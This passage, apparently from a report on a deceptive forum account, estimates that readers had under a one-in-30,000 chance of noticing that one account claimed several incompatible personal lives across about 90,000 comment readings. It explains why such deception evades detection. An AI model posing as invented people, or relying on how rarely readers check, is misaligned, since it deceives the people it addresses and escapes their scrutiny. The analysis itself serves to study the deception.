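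Only a few people read any one comment on a forum, even if the forum has millions of members. If fifty people read each of these comments, there were about 90,000 readings, and nobody publicly voiced suspicion. In that case, the chance that a reader would notice and report the deception was probably below one in 30,000. Readers could also check very little, because nobody can verify what an anonymous stranger says about his own life. A member who compared many of the comments might have noticed that the same account claimed several incompatible lives, but members had no particular reason to look up a stranger's earlier comments after reading one that seemed helpful.
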